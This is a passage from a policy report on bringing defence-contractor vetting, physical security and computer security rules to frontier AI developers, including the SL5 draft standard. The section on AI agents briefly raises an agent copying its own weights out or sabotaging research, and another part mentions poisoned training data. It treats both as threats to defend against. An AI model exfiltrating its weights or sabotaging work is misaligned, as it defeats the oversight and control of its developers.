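A cleared company requests a clearance for an employee whose work requires classified information; individuals cannot apply on their own. The employee fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental-health history, often going back seven or ten years. Lying on the form is a federal crime. The government has designed a simpler replacement but collected only about 300 copies of it between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform.

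A Secret clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation, which is mostly record checks. Investigators compare the applicant's form with police, credit and employment records, and interview people only if something needs explaining. A Top Secret clearance requires a Tier 5 investigation, which adds interviews with the applicant, colleagues, neighbours and friends. The government is replacing its five tiers with three, and in April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards.

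Investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator at DCSA decides the case using thirteen guidelines from SEAD 4, a directive issued by the Director of National Intelligence. The first three cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven concern character and vulnerability: sexual behaviour, personal conduct (mainly dishonesty), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime. The others cover mishandling protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers.

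Each guideline lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that make those concerns less serious. For example, a medical debt that someone is steadily paying off is less worrying than a gambling debt they tried to hide. The adjudicator considers the whole person but must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so a refusal is not a finding of disloyalty. An American AI researcher with parents in Shanghai might have a difficult case despite having done nothing wrong, because a foreign government could pressure the parents.

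If DCSA does not think it can clear a contractor's employee, the employee receives a written statement of reasons. They can answer it and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, where they can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The losing side can appeal to a board. Courts rarely review the outcome, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally leave these decisions to the executive branch.

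### The backlog and the promise of AI

Adjudication now takes longer than investigation. ClearanceJobs reports that an initial Top Secret case for a contractor takes 243 days on average, with 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate it and 126 to adjudicate it. For Secret cases, the same stages take 21, 59 and 117 days. Industry members of NISPPAC complained in March 2026 that adjudication was taking longer and asked DCSA to explain why.

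These averages cover every case, whereas older ones left out the slowest tenth. Using the old method, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, so the rise to 243 does not prove that the process has slowed. Jones, in *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, reports that GAO found that 86 percent of the government timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate. GAO traced some of the errors to a DCSA miscalculation.

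The Performance Accountability Council reports that the backlog of investigations fell from 259,000 cases in mid-2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000. A companion document, the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), describes a steeper rise, from 98,000 in January to over 152,000. The council does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

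DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, who works on analytics at the agency, said AI could cut parts of a check from months to hours (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software would make what Nehmer called "little tiny decisions" and pass them to a human. He did not specify which AI tools the agency would use, according to Developments Today's *Pentagon clearance agency outlines a narrower but important AI role*.

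A service called eVetting already decides uncomplicated cases without manual review, and 39 of a targeted 68 agencies had adopted it by mid-2026. But faster investigation alone would leave most of the wait, since the average wait for a Top Secret case would still be 146 days even if the investigation took no time. DCSA's record with software is also a reason for some caution. The Defense Department expected its new background-investigation system to be complete in 2019, but GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) was still describing repeated delays in February 2026.

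### Watching people after they are cleared

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with clearances every few years. DCSA stopped taking requests for these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractor staff now update their questionnaire every five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*, and continuous vetting is supposed to catch problems in between. It combines automated record checks with some investigation after particular events, according to GAO. An arrest or a bankruptcy can set off an alert within days, whereas the old system might have missed it for years.

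An investigator still has to look into each alert. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the number of alert cases waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA also has trouble reaching some of the people concerned, and contractors complain that it has no deadline for closing a case. An employee with an open alert may stay in a sensitive job for months, which is a security risk if the alert is serious. The employee may also be unable to move to a new project, even if the alert is trivial.

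A similar dispute arose inside the government in September 2026. An inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). Homeland Security officials replied that it was wrong to suggest the employees had gone for years without appropriate vetting.

People with clearances must also tell their security officer about foreign travel, close and continuing relationships with foreigners, arrests, serious money problems and any approach that might come from a foreign intelligence service. The company must pass on adverse information about its cleared staff, and must report suspicious contacts even when the employee did nothing wrong. DCSA received more than 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in one year, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious.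 An uncleared AI company can ask its staff for similar reports, but it has no counterintelligence agency to compare them with reports from other companies.

### The citizenship rule

Under the NISP rule, only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible however long they have lived in the country. Naturalised citizens and citizens with a second nationality are eligible, although their foreign ties may be considered under the guidelines.

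A non-citizen can see classified information only through a limited access authorization, which covers specified information up to Secret. The person must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a particular government contract, and there must be no cleared or clearable citizen readily available. Investigators must also be able to check the person's previous ten years, which may be impossible if the person spent them in a hostile country.

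A limited access authorization cannot cover Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence information or communications security material, such as the keys and equipment that protect secret messages. It also excludes anything the United States has not approved for release to the person's country, and secrets that another government supplied in confidence. A British engineer might therefore qualify to see some Secret radar data that an equally skilled Chinese engineer almost certainly could not see.

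#### The 800 posts

The citizenship rule does not currently apply to the example developer's weights, because nobody has classified them. If Congress made the weights Secret and required ordinary clearances for access, the 400 Americans could apply, and the 400 non-citizens would lose access. Few of the non-citizens could get a limited access authorization, because the company trained the model without a government contract. Even if Congress dropped the contract requirement, the developer would struggle to show that no citizen could do the work, since half of its team are citizens.

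The Americans would face a long wait. A company can normally submit ordinary staff for clearance only after it has been cleared itself, which for the example developer would be around 1 October 2027 at the Secret level. The average employee would be cleared 197 days later, in mid-April 2028. At the Top Secret level, the company would be cleared in mid-November 2027 and the average employee in mid-July 2028. DCSA can grant interim clearances after early checks, which would let many employees start sooner.

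DCSA has the capacity for 400 more cases. Overbaugh (2026) told a House committee in *Overbaugh Written Statement* that the agency carried out 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations in fiscal 2025. The developer's cases would add about 0.3 percent to that workload. DCSA charges $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, or $6,240 with adjudication, so the total would be roughly $2.4 million to $2.5 million. The government would normally pay this for a defence contractor.

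If the statute took effect at once, nobody at the company could lawfully handle the model until clearances arrived months later, even to protect it from theft or repair its safeguards. Congress would have to let existing staff keep working while DCSA investigated them, so they would have access to the weights before the government knew whether to trust them.

Even today, the rule would bar a Canadian engineer who had built the model's safeguards from reading a Top Secret government report on how to defeat them. Officials might write a Secret version and approve it for release to Canada, but they would have to do this for each report and each nationality.

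### Vetting by the company

Export law has long allowed companies to employ foreigners in workplaces with sensitive technology. Such a company writes a technology control plan that sets out who may use the technology and on what conditions. DCSA requires similar plans from some foreign-owned firms. The Commerce Department expects a company's plan to cover management commitment, physical and computer security, staff screening, training and self-inspection. In July 2026 Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argued in Just Security that every frontier developer should have a plan if its foreign staff might gain access to controlled information.

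Khawam and Schnabel would vet people according to the harm their access could do. The example developer's 800 staff all need the weights for their work, but many could use the model through tools that don't let them copy the weights. If 720 could work this way, the company would have to concentrate its vetting on the other 80.

| Access | Staff at the example developer | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|---|
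| No access to unreleased models | 3,200 | Immigration status and a search of government watch lists |
| Can query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests | 720 | A review of travel, continuing contacts and financial ties in countries of concern |
| Can move raw weights or disable safeguards | 80 | A detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from SEAD 4, and continuous vetting |

They would also have developers log staff prompts and the model's outputs. In an ordinary engineering firm, a log of opened files shows who has seen the controlled drawings, but a model can produce controlled information without anyone opening a file.

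The review of contacts is adapted from the arms-export rules, under which some transfers depend on a person's ties to certain countries and not on nationality alone. Such a review is fairer than a ban based on nationality and probably more useful, because a citizen with a secret business partner in Beijing may be a greater risk than a Chinese researcher who cut ties there years ago. But most people from China have family there whom they visit and phone. A strict reviewer could count all of that as continuing contact and exclude nearly everyone the nationality rule would have excluded.

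#### Licences for foreign staff

A company still needs a deemed-export licence for a vetted employee when the law requires one. It must apply separately for each foreign person and send a résumé, which officials study for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. If a model's answer counts as military technical data under the separate arms-export rules, the stated policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens.

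The number of licences depends on how narrowly the company can limit access. Suppose 150 of the example developer's 400 non-citizens are permanent residents, who need no licence. If the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights and treated everyone in the 800 posts as having access, the company might need 250 licences. If it counted only the 80 people who can copy the weights, and they had the same mix of nationalities, the company would need about 25. Limiting access this way would not have helped Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026, because the export-control letter did not distinguish between kinds of access.

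#### California's law on investigative reports

Many leading developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act gives job applicants and employees rights over background reports. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. These rights protect people from losing a job over a false report they never saw, but they could also let a suspected spy find out what the company knows.

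Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies may be unable to do foreign-influence checks under this law. He said that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the relevant state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

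Federal law also generally forbids employers to reject people because of their citizenship status unless another law requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department finding that its export-control checks had discriminated against some immigrants with permission to work. A developer that rejects all foreign applicants as a precaution against breaking another federal law could therefore be discriminating illegally.

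#### The government's offer of help

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It tells the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, shared threat intelligence and joint security research.

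The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October. As of early December, no public announcement showed whether they had met the deadline or vetted any AI employees. They could have signed agreements without announcing them, or met the deadline with partnerships that didn't include vetting, which the memorandum makes optional.

Government vetting could ease the difficulty in California. An agency could search its own secret files and tell the company only whether it advised giving someone access, so the sensitive details would never enter a report that the employee could request. But the employee might then lose their job because of advice they could not see or answer. A defence contractor's employee gets a statement of reasons and a hearing, and an AI researcher should get something similar if the government's advice can end their career.

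#### Former spies on the payroll

Developers have been hiring their own counterintelligence staff in the meantime. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for such work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, and the chip company Nvidia had hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. The counts come from the workforce data company Revelio Labs and depend on how it classifies jobs, so the growth is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

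Some of the new staff monitor their colleagues. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and it expected more to try. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleges that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

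Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and research. They identified personnel vetting adapted to AI as a priority but did not rate it among the ten most important. Two of those ten were technical ways of protecting weights, which would limit what even a trusted employee could steal.

### Whether vetting stops thieves

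Several people have passed government vetting and then betrayed their employers. In 1974, Christopher Boyce, the 21-year-old son of a former FBI agent, joined TRW, a California company that worked on CIA spy satellites. TRW soon assigned him to a vault that handled secret communications. He and a childhood friend sold satellite and cipher secrets to the Soviet Union until their arrest in January 1977. Boyce told a Senate subcommittee in 1985 that the investigators who cleared him had not interviewed his friends, who would have given them plenty of reasons to worry.

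USIS, a private company, did a large share of the government's background investigations in the 2000s and early 2010s. The Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 it certified at least 665,000 cases, about 40 percent of its total, as complete without doing the final quality review it had promised. USIS gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the claim in 2015, so no court ruled on it. The case does not show how many of the people investigated were untrustworthy, and most were presumably fine.

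USIS reinvestigated Edward Snowden in 2011, and a government review later criticised the work as thin. Snowden then copied a huge number of National Security Agency documents while working for contractors in Hawaii, first Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton, and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. A thorough check might not have stopped him, because he had no large debts or foreign paymaster to find and acted on political beliefs that seem to have hardened while he was doing secret work. His job as a systems administrator also gave him access to far more documents than he needed to read.

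The theft of hacking tools from Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris, is the case most similar to the theft of a dangerous model. Trenchant developed software for breaking into computers and sold it to the US government and its allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, was an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold at least eight components to a Russian broker that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He reportedly oversaw the company's inquiry into a leak while he was stealing from it. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge later sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, so the case concerned valuable private technology rather than a breach of the classification rules.

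Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google, needed no clearance for his job. From May 2022 he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Google discovered the uploads only in December 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A review of his foreign business ties might well have caught him, and so might a system for detecting when an engineer copies a thousand files.

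The cases of Boyce, Snowden, Williams and Ding are better evidence about how insiders steal than about whether vetting works. All four men stole material they could reach through their jobs, and limits on copying would have made each theft harder. The first three cases don't show that vetting is useless, and Ding's doesn't show that AI companies need it, because a list of known thieves leaves out people whom investigators turned away, people who never applied because they expected to fail, and thieves who were never caught. Organisations with many secrets also search harder for spies, so they may find more of them even if they have fewer.

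To measure what vetting achieves, researchers would need annual theft rates for cleared staff and for similar uncleared staff with equally valuable secrets. Nobody publishes those figures, and famous cases cannot replace them. If the example developer suffered one theft every ten years among its 800 staff in sensitive roles, its rate would be one theft per 8,000 people per year. At that rate, the 948,000 contractor employees in continuous vetting would commit about 119 thefts a year, far more than prosecutors bring to court in any year. Vetting may explain part of the difference, but many cleared people also have nothing a foreign government would pay for, and some thefts are never discovered.

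## Securing the buildings and computers where models are trained

Companies vet people to decide whom to trust with secrets, and use physical and computer security to limit what anyone, trusted or not, can take. The NISP rule has detailed requirements for both kinds of security, but they suit documents and small isolated networks best. A frontier model sits in a data centre with many thousands of chips, which technicians and researchers are constantly repairing and using. In March 2026 an industry group published a draft standard for protecting these data centres. It goes well beyond the NISP rule, and parts of it depend on security features that chip makers did not yet offer.

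### Rooms, safes and alarms

A company with approval to store secrets can keep them in a government-approved safe, a vault or an "open storage area", a specially built room where staff can leave classified material out. Many contractors still call such a room a "closed area", the older name. The radar company could keep its documents in a safe, but it would need a room for a bench of secret test equipment.

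Under the eCFR, Top Secret material in a safe needs extra protection, such as a check by a cleared employee every two hours or an alarm that brings guards within 15 minutes. DCSA can allow the guards 30 minutes where traffic or distance makes 15 unrealistic. The eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* requires the people who monitor the alarms to have Secret clearances, but the first guards to arrive may be uncleared. If those guards find damage and the alarm won't reset, they wait outside for someone with a clearance.

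The company must also post notices that people entering or leaving may be searched, and it can select people at random. These searches are a reasonable precaution against someone walking out with a binder, but a weak defence against the theft of model weights, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

Intelligence material must be kept in a stricter type of room, called a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with soundproofing, alarms and often shielding against stray radio signals that could reveal what the computers inside are doing. People must leave their phones outside. Industry members told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accrediting a facility was taking 12 to 18 months. They also complained that a new government tool for assessing radio leakage seemed to rate every case as high risk, which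 would force companies to do expensive rebuilding. Approval has become easier for ordinary open storage areas, which companies have been able to approve themselves since January 2026 by following DCSA's procedures.

### Getting a computer system approved

A company cannot put classified information on a computer until DCSA has authorised the system. The eCFR lists seven steps for authorising and monitoring a system. Suppose the radar company wants a lab with ten workstations. To prepare, it appoints a security manager for the system and decides who will run it. It then categorises the system by how much harm a leak, tampering or an outage would do, selects security controls from a government catalogue, implements them and assesses whether they work. DCSA reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the lab. If it does, the company monitors the system, and a change that affects security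 may require a new authorisation.

DCSA's *NISP eMASS Facilitates Successful Package Submission* advises companies to submit a complete plan at least 90 days before they need the system, which leaves time for an on-site assessment and corrections. The review took an average of 64 days in early 2026, according to the agency's report to NISPPAC. That figure presumably excludes the months a company spends building the lab and writing its plan.

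Costs vary too much to give a typical figure. A laptop that never leaves an approved room may cost little beyond staff time, but a company without such a room has to build one. Congress thought the expense serious enough to create a pilot programme in which small contractors and universities rent classified computing from a provider. Delays are expensive too. A Defense Department official told NISPPAC that an Air Force pilot programme had shortened the process of giving contractors access to intelligence material by 60 to 80 percent, and had recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work.

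Companies keep classified systems off the public internet, although some connect to SIPRNet, the government's network for Secret information. Staff move files in and out on disks. DCSA's *RMF FAQ* (2018) treats the people who make these transfers as privileged users, meaning people with special powers over a system. Neto's training course, *ISSM 101 for DCSA Authorized Systems*, tells security managers to document every transfer, as well as maintenance and audits. The company's annual self-inspection also covers its classified systems.

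If a classified file ends up on the wrong machine, the agency that owns the information decides whether the company may wipe the drive or must destroy it. One mistake in a data centre could spread a file across many solid-state drives, which are hard to wipe reliably. As of March 2026, officials and contractors were still working out how to handle this.

Under the NISP rule, a system needs moderate protection against leaks and low protection against tampering unless a contract specifies otherwise. That suits radar documents, but an AI developer has to worry about tampering as well as theft, because someone who secretly altered a model during training could give it hidden behaviour that appears only after release.

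### RAND's five levels

AI companies usually discuss security using a scale from RAND, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
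| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met Level 3. Developers' later statements are hard to place on the scale. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, which included limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. Anthropic aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders or a determined state. The protections are roughly equivalent to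 Level 3 without full protection against insiders.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended Levels 2 to 4 for different dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's framework that year used its own categories. These documents describe what the companies intend to do, so they don't show which level either company would meet if tested.

### The Level 5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), credits OpenAI's head of security and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency among its contributors, although a credit does not imply endorsement. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. For other measures, it builds on Impact Level 6,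 which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle Secret information.

Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it would keep the model weights in a "weight enclave", a smaller isolated area in a single building. Other computers on the network could send the model questions and receive answers but could not copy the weights.

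The draft's most distinctive measure is a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclave. Weights are so much larger than a typical answer that a slow enough connection can let answers out while making theft of the weights take months or years, even if nobody notices the thief.

Suppose the example developer's weights take up one terabyte, and it wants stealing them over the connection to take at least a year. It must then cap outgoing data at 10¹² bytes divided by 31.5 million seconds, or about 32 kilobytes per second. A token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step, takes up about four bytes, so the enclave could send out around 8,000 tokens per second. That is enough for 160 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each, but a developer that automates its research may want many thousands of agents.

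The developer could stretch the allowance by sending out only final answers and keeping the model's reasoning inside, as the draft suggests. A thief could compress the weights, and storing each number in a quarter of the space would cut the year to three months. The limit is also less useful against distillation, because a rival can train its model on the same answers the developer wants to send out.

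The draft would make it very difficult to spread a training run across several sites, as some developers do, because enclaves could not connect directly to each other and any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of disks a day, but call this speculative.

### Running a data centre as a secure room

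#### Builders and technicians

Uncleared workers can build an ordinary classified room, because it contains no secrets until they leave. Rooms for intelligence material generally need American builders and a plan for supervising the site, because builders can hide listening devices in the structure. Soviet workers did this in Moscow when they cast the concrete for a new American embassy. American officials stopped construction in 1985 and later had American workers rebuild the top floors.

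A data centre needs technicians for as long as it operates. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. Software can handle some of these, but others require a technician to replace a part. Under the draft, a technician without the highest level of private vetting would need an escort throughout the visit.

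#### Cloud operators and chips

Many developers rent their computers from cloud companies, whose staff control the buildings and much of the software. If the weights were classified, the cloud company would be a subcontractor under the NISP rule and would need its own facility clearance and approval to store classified material.

Confidential computing could reduce the need to trust the operator. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so the people running the machine cannot read it. Gekker and colleagues consulted specialists, who ranked it fourth in importance among their security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

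Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips still fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's main processor for protection, and they are not protected against an attacker who physically opens the machine. The draft calls for an AI chip that can lock out its own host and detect tampering. Manufacturers must design these features in before production, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its supplier years earlier.

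#### Foreign-made parts

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that Chinese-made components could give spies hidden access to American data centres and that buyers often had no alternative. The report also described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could disable a data centre. Gladstone relied heavily on inside access, so outsiders cannot easily check these findings.

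The SL5 draft would have developers keep a list of suppliers, inspect samples with methods such as X-rays, and pass encrypted traffic between sites through two devices from different makers. It does not call for removing every foreign part. The Defense Department has a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can normally use it only for government contracts.

#### Updates and outside data

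Staff on an isolated network cannot download security updates directly, so they have to check each one, copy it to a disk and carry it in. Contractors at the NISPPAC meeting asked officials what to do about encryption devices that need an internet connection to validate their updates.

The draft would allow only tested and digitally signed code near the weights. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Checking signatures alone would not have stopped that attack, because SolarWinds had signed the update. The AI developer's testers would have had to find the code, and any flaws that the update fixed would have stayed unpatched while they looked.

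New training data is harder to secure. Text from the internet can contain passages designed to corrupt a model, so the draft would hold all outside data in a separate area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available method reliably detects passages planted by a skilled attacker.

#### Researchers without the internet

AI researchers are used to installing software from the internet, reading new papers as they work and joining video calls from home. Under the draft, any computer that can reach protected information must be in a shielded room with no phones, wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. To use ordinary computers, they would have to walk to another part of the building.

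The escort rule would be even more disruptive. Only people with the highest level of private vetting could enter the shielded rooms unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present. The example developer had planned to reserve that level for the 80 people who can copy weights, while the other 720 used the model through restricted tools. Because those tools would now be inside the rooms, each of the 80 would have to escort nine colleagues all day, or the company would have to vet all 800 people to the highest level.

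The draft would restrict the company's foreign staff and its London office less. It has no citizenship rule and allows a network to include distant offices that meet the full standard, but it does not resolve how to screen foreign citizens as thoroughly as Americans.

### AI agents on a secure network

The NISP rule does not mention AI agents. Its requirements for users are written for people, who can protect a password, accept monitoring and face prosecution if the monitoring reveals a crime. DCSA would probably treat an agent as software and hold the cleared person who started it responsible. Holding that person responsible seems fair if the agent edits one file under supervision, but less fair if it runs a thousand experiments overnight.

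Need to know is also hard to apply. An engineer cleared for one secret project could ask an agent to search another project's files. The company can prevent this by giving the agent only the permissions of the person using it. But if the company has trained the model on both projects, the model may reveal one project's secrets to someone cleared only for the other, and file permissions won't prevent that.

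The SL5 draft allows for agents that write code and run experiments. The model runs inside the enclave that holds its weights, but the code it writes runs in confined environments elsewhere on the network. Agents can therefore experiment without a person reviewing every line, and no unreviewed code runs in the enclave.

An agent might also try to copy its own weights out or sabotage research. The draft includes this in its description of the threat but leaves specific countermeasures to a later version, because defences against foreign spies overlap with what is needed. The limit on outgoing data, for instance, applies to both a spy and the model. Gekker and colleagues ranked rules for what agents may do as the third-highest priority in the field, so specialists do not seem to regard the problem as solved.

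### Level 5 compared with the NISP rule

| Control | NISP rule | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | Safe, vault or open storage area, with stricter rooms for intelligence material | Intelligence-grade rooms for every computer that can reach protected information |
| Outside connections | Only those that DCSA has authorised, such as SIPRNet | None, although secure sites can connect to each other |
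| Data leaving the system | Approved staff make and log transfers | A physical limit on data leaving the weight enclave |
| Software changes | Reauthorisation if a change affects security | Only tested and signed code near the weights |
| Hardware | Controls from a government catalogue | Chips that lock out their host and resist tampering |
| Tampering with data | Low protection by default | Screening of all outside data |
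| Staff | Government clearance and need to know | Five levels of private vetting, with two people present in secure rooms |
| AI agents | No specific provision | Unreviewed code runs away from the weights |
| Final approval | DCSA | The company's own security chief or site manager |

The SL5 draft is stricter than the NISP rule on almost every technical point, but the NISP rule has much stronger enforcement. A contractor can lose its clearance after a bad inspection, whereas a developer under the draft would certify its own compliance. That is a serious weakness when a company must choose between delaying a training run and overlooking a fault. Thiergart and colleagues list self-certification as an open question, and they think private vetting may be inadequate against the most capable states without government help.

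### Whether a developer could build it

The Energy Department's laboratories were the first to host finished frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos with roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU chips. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one, so hosting these models is only limited evidence that a developer could train a frontier model under the same conditions.

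Under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that offers developers help with vetting, the Energy Department would also commission new high-security computing facilities, and the NSA would help companies make their data centres more secure. According to Horizon, the NSA and US Cyber Command were studying how to run commercial models on the most highly classified systems. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level.

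Some experts cited in The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* believe that commercial products can't currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. If they are right, a developer has to choose between isolating its best model and accepting that China or Russia may be able to steal it. A model that serves millions of customers over the internet can't be on an isolated network, so Level 5 suits a model that the developer uses only for its own research.

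The draft gives no costs, but a rough calculation shows how expensive delay could be. Suppose the example developer buys 50,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $1.5 billion in total, and expects them to be competitive for four years. Each day they sit idle wastes about $1 million, so a 64-day wait for authorisation would cost about $66 million and a 12-month wait for accreditation about $375 million. A developer that planned a new building for this purpose could get much of the approval done during construction, while one converting a working data centre would probably have to shut down parts of it.

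### Thefts from unclassified networks

According to GAO, foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from American industry thousands of times a year. Some of the most damaging known thefts did not require breaking into a classified system. The NISP rule leaves the security of a contractor's unclassified networks to its contracts, and those networks can hold a lot of valuable design data.

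*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2009 that hackers had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter, partly through contractors' computers. They apparently did not reach the most sensitive files, which were on computers not connected to the internet. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping hackers in China steal data from American defence contractors, including Boeing. The hackers claimed to have taken about 630,000 files on the C-17 military transport plane.

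In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor, *The Washington Post* reported that June. The files included plans for a supersonic missile that submarines could fire at ships. The contractor had kept them on an unclassified network, although officials said the material might count as classified when combined. The Defense Department has since begun phasing in cybersecurity assessments for contractors' unclassified networks.

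An AI developer could make the same mistake by guarding its weights and neglecting everything else. The Cipher Brief notes that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and saw details of how its AI systems worked. A rival with enough chips could use such details to train a similar model without stealing any weights.

The SL5 draft therefore also requires developers to protect research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. The example developer would have to move conversations about training methods, and most of the researchers who have them, into the shielded rooms. If it left those conversations on an ordinary chat server, a thief could learn how to build the model without breaking into the enclave.

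## Deciding what may be published, shared or released

Locked rooms and isolated networks stop people from taking secrets, but a cleared company also needs a way to approve the release of information, because its engineers write papers, its customers ask questions, and most secrets eventually stop needing protection. Under the rules, permission to develop something does not include permission to release it. The radar company can improve its secret receiver for years without gaining the right to publish the design. US law makes no such distinction for a privately trained AI model. The closest equivalent is Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test their models before release. The White House has not made the framework for this testing public.

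### How secrets leave a cleared company

A classification guide is an agency's list of which facts about a programme are secret, at what level and until when. An official with authority to classify information approves the guide, and the agency must review it at least every five years. For the radar, the guide might classify the operating frequencies as Secret for 15 years, classify test results as Secret only if they reveal the frequencies, and leave the receiver's size unclassified. Engineers can then mark their own documents by looking up each fact, so officials don't have to judge every page.

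Suppose an engineer wants to give a conference talk on how the receiver filters out noise. Nothing in the talk is Secret, but the NISP rule bars the company from disclosing unclassified information about a classified contract until it passes the review specified in the contract. The reviewer checks the talk against the guide and looks for facts that are unclassified individually but could be classified as a compilation. Without a review, the company can announce little more than that it has won the contract and roughly what the work is.

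People who have had access to intelligence material generally have to submit their writing on related subjects for review before they publish it, and this duty lasts for life. Five former intelligence and military employees argued in *Edgar v. Haines* that this system was vague and open to favouritism, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021.

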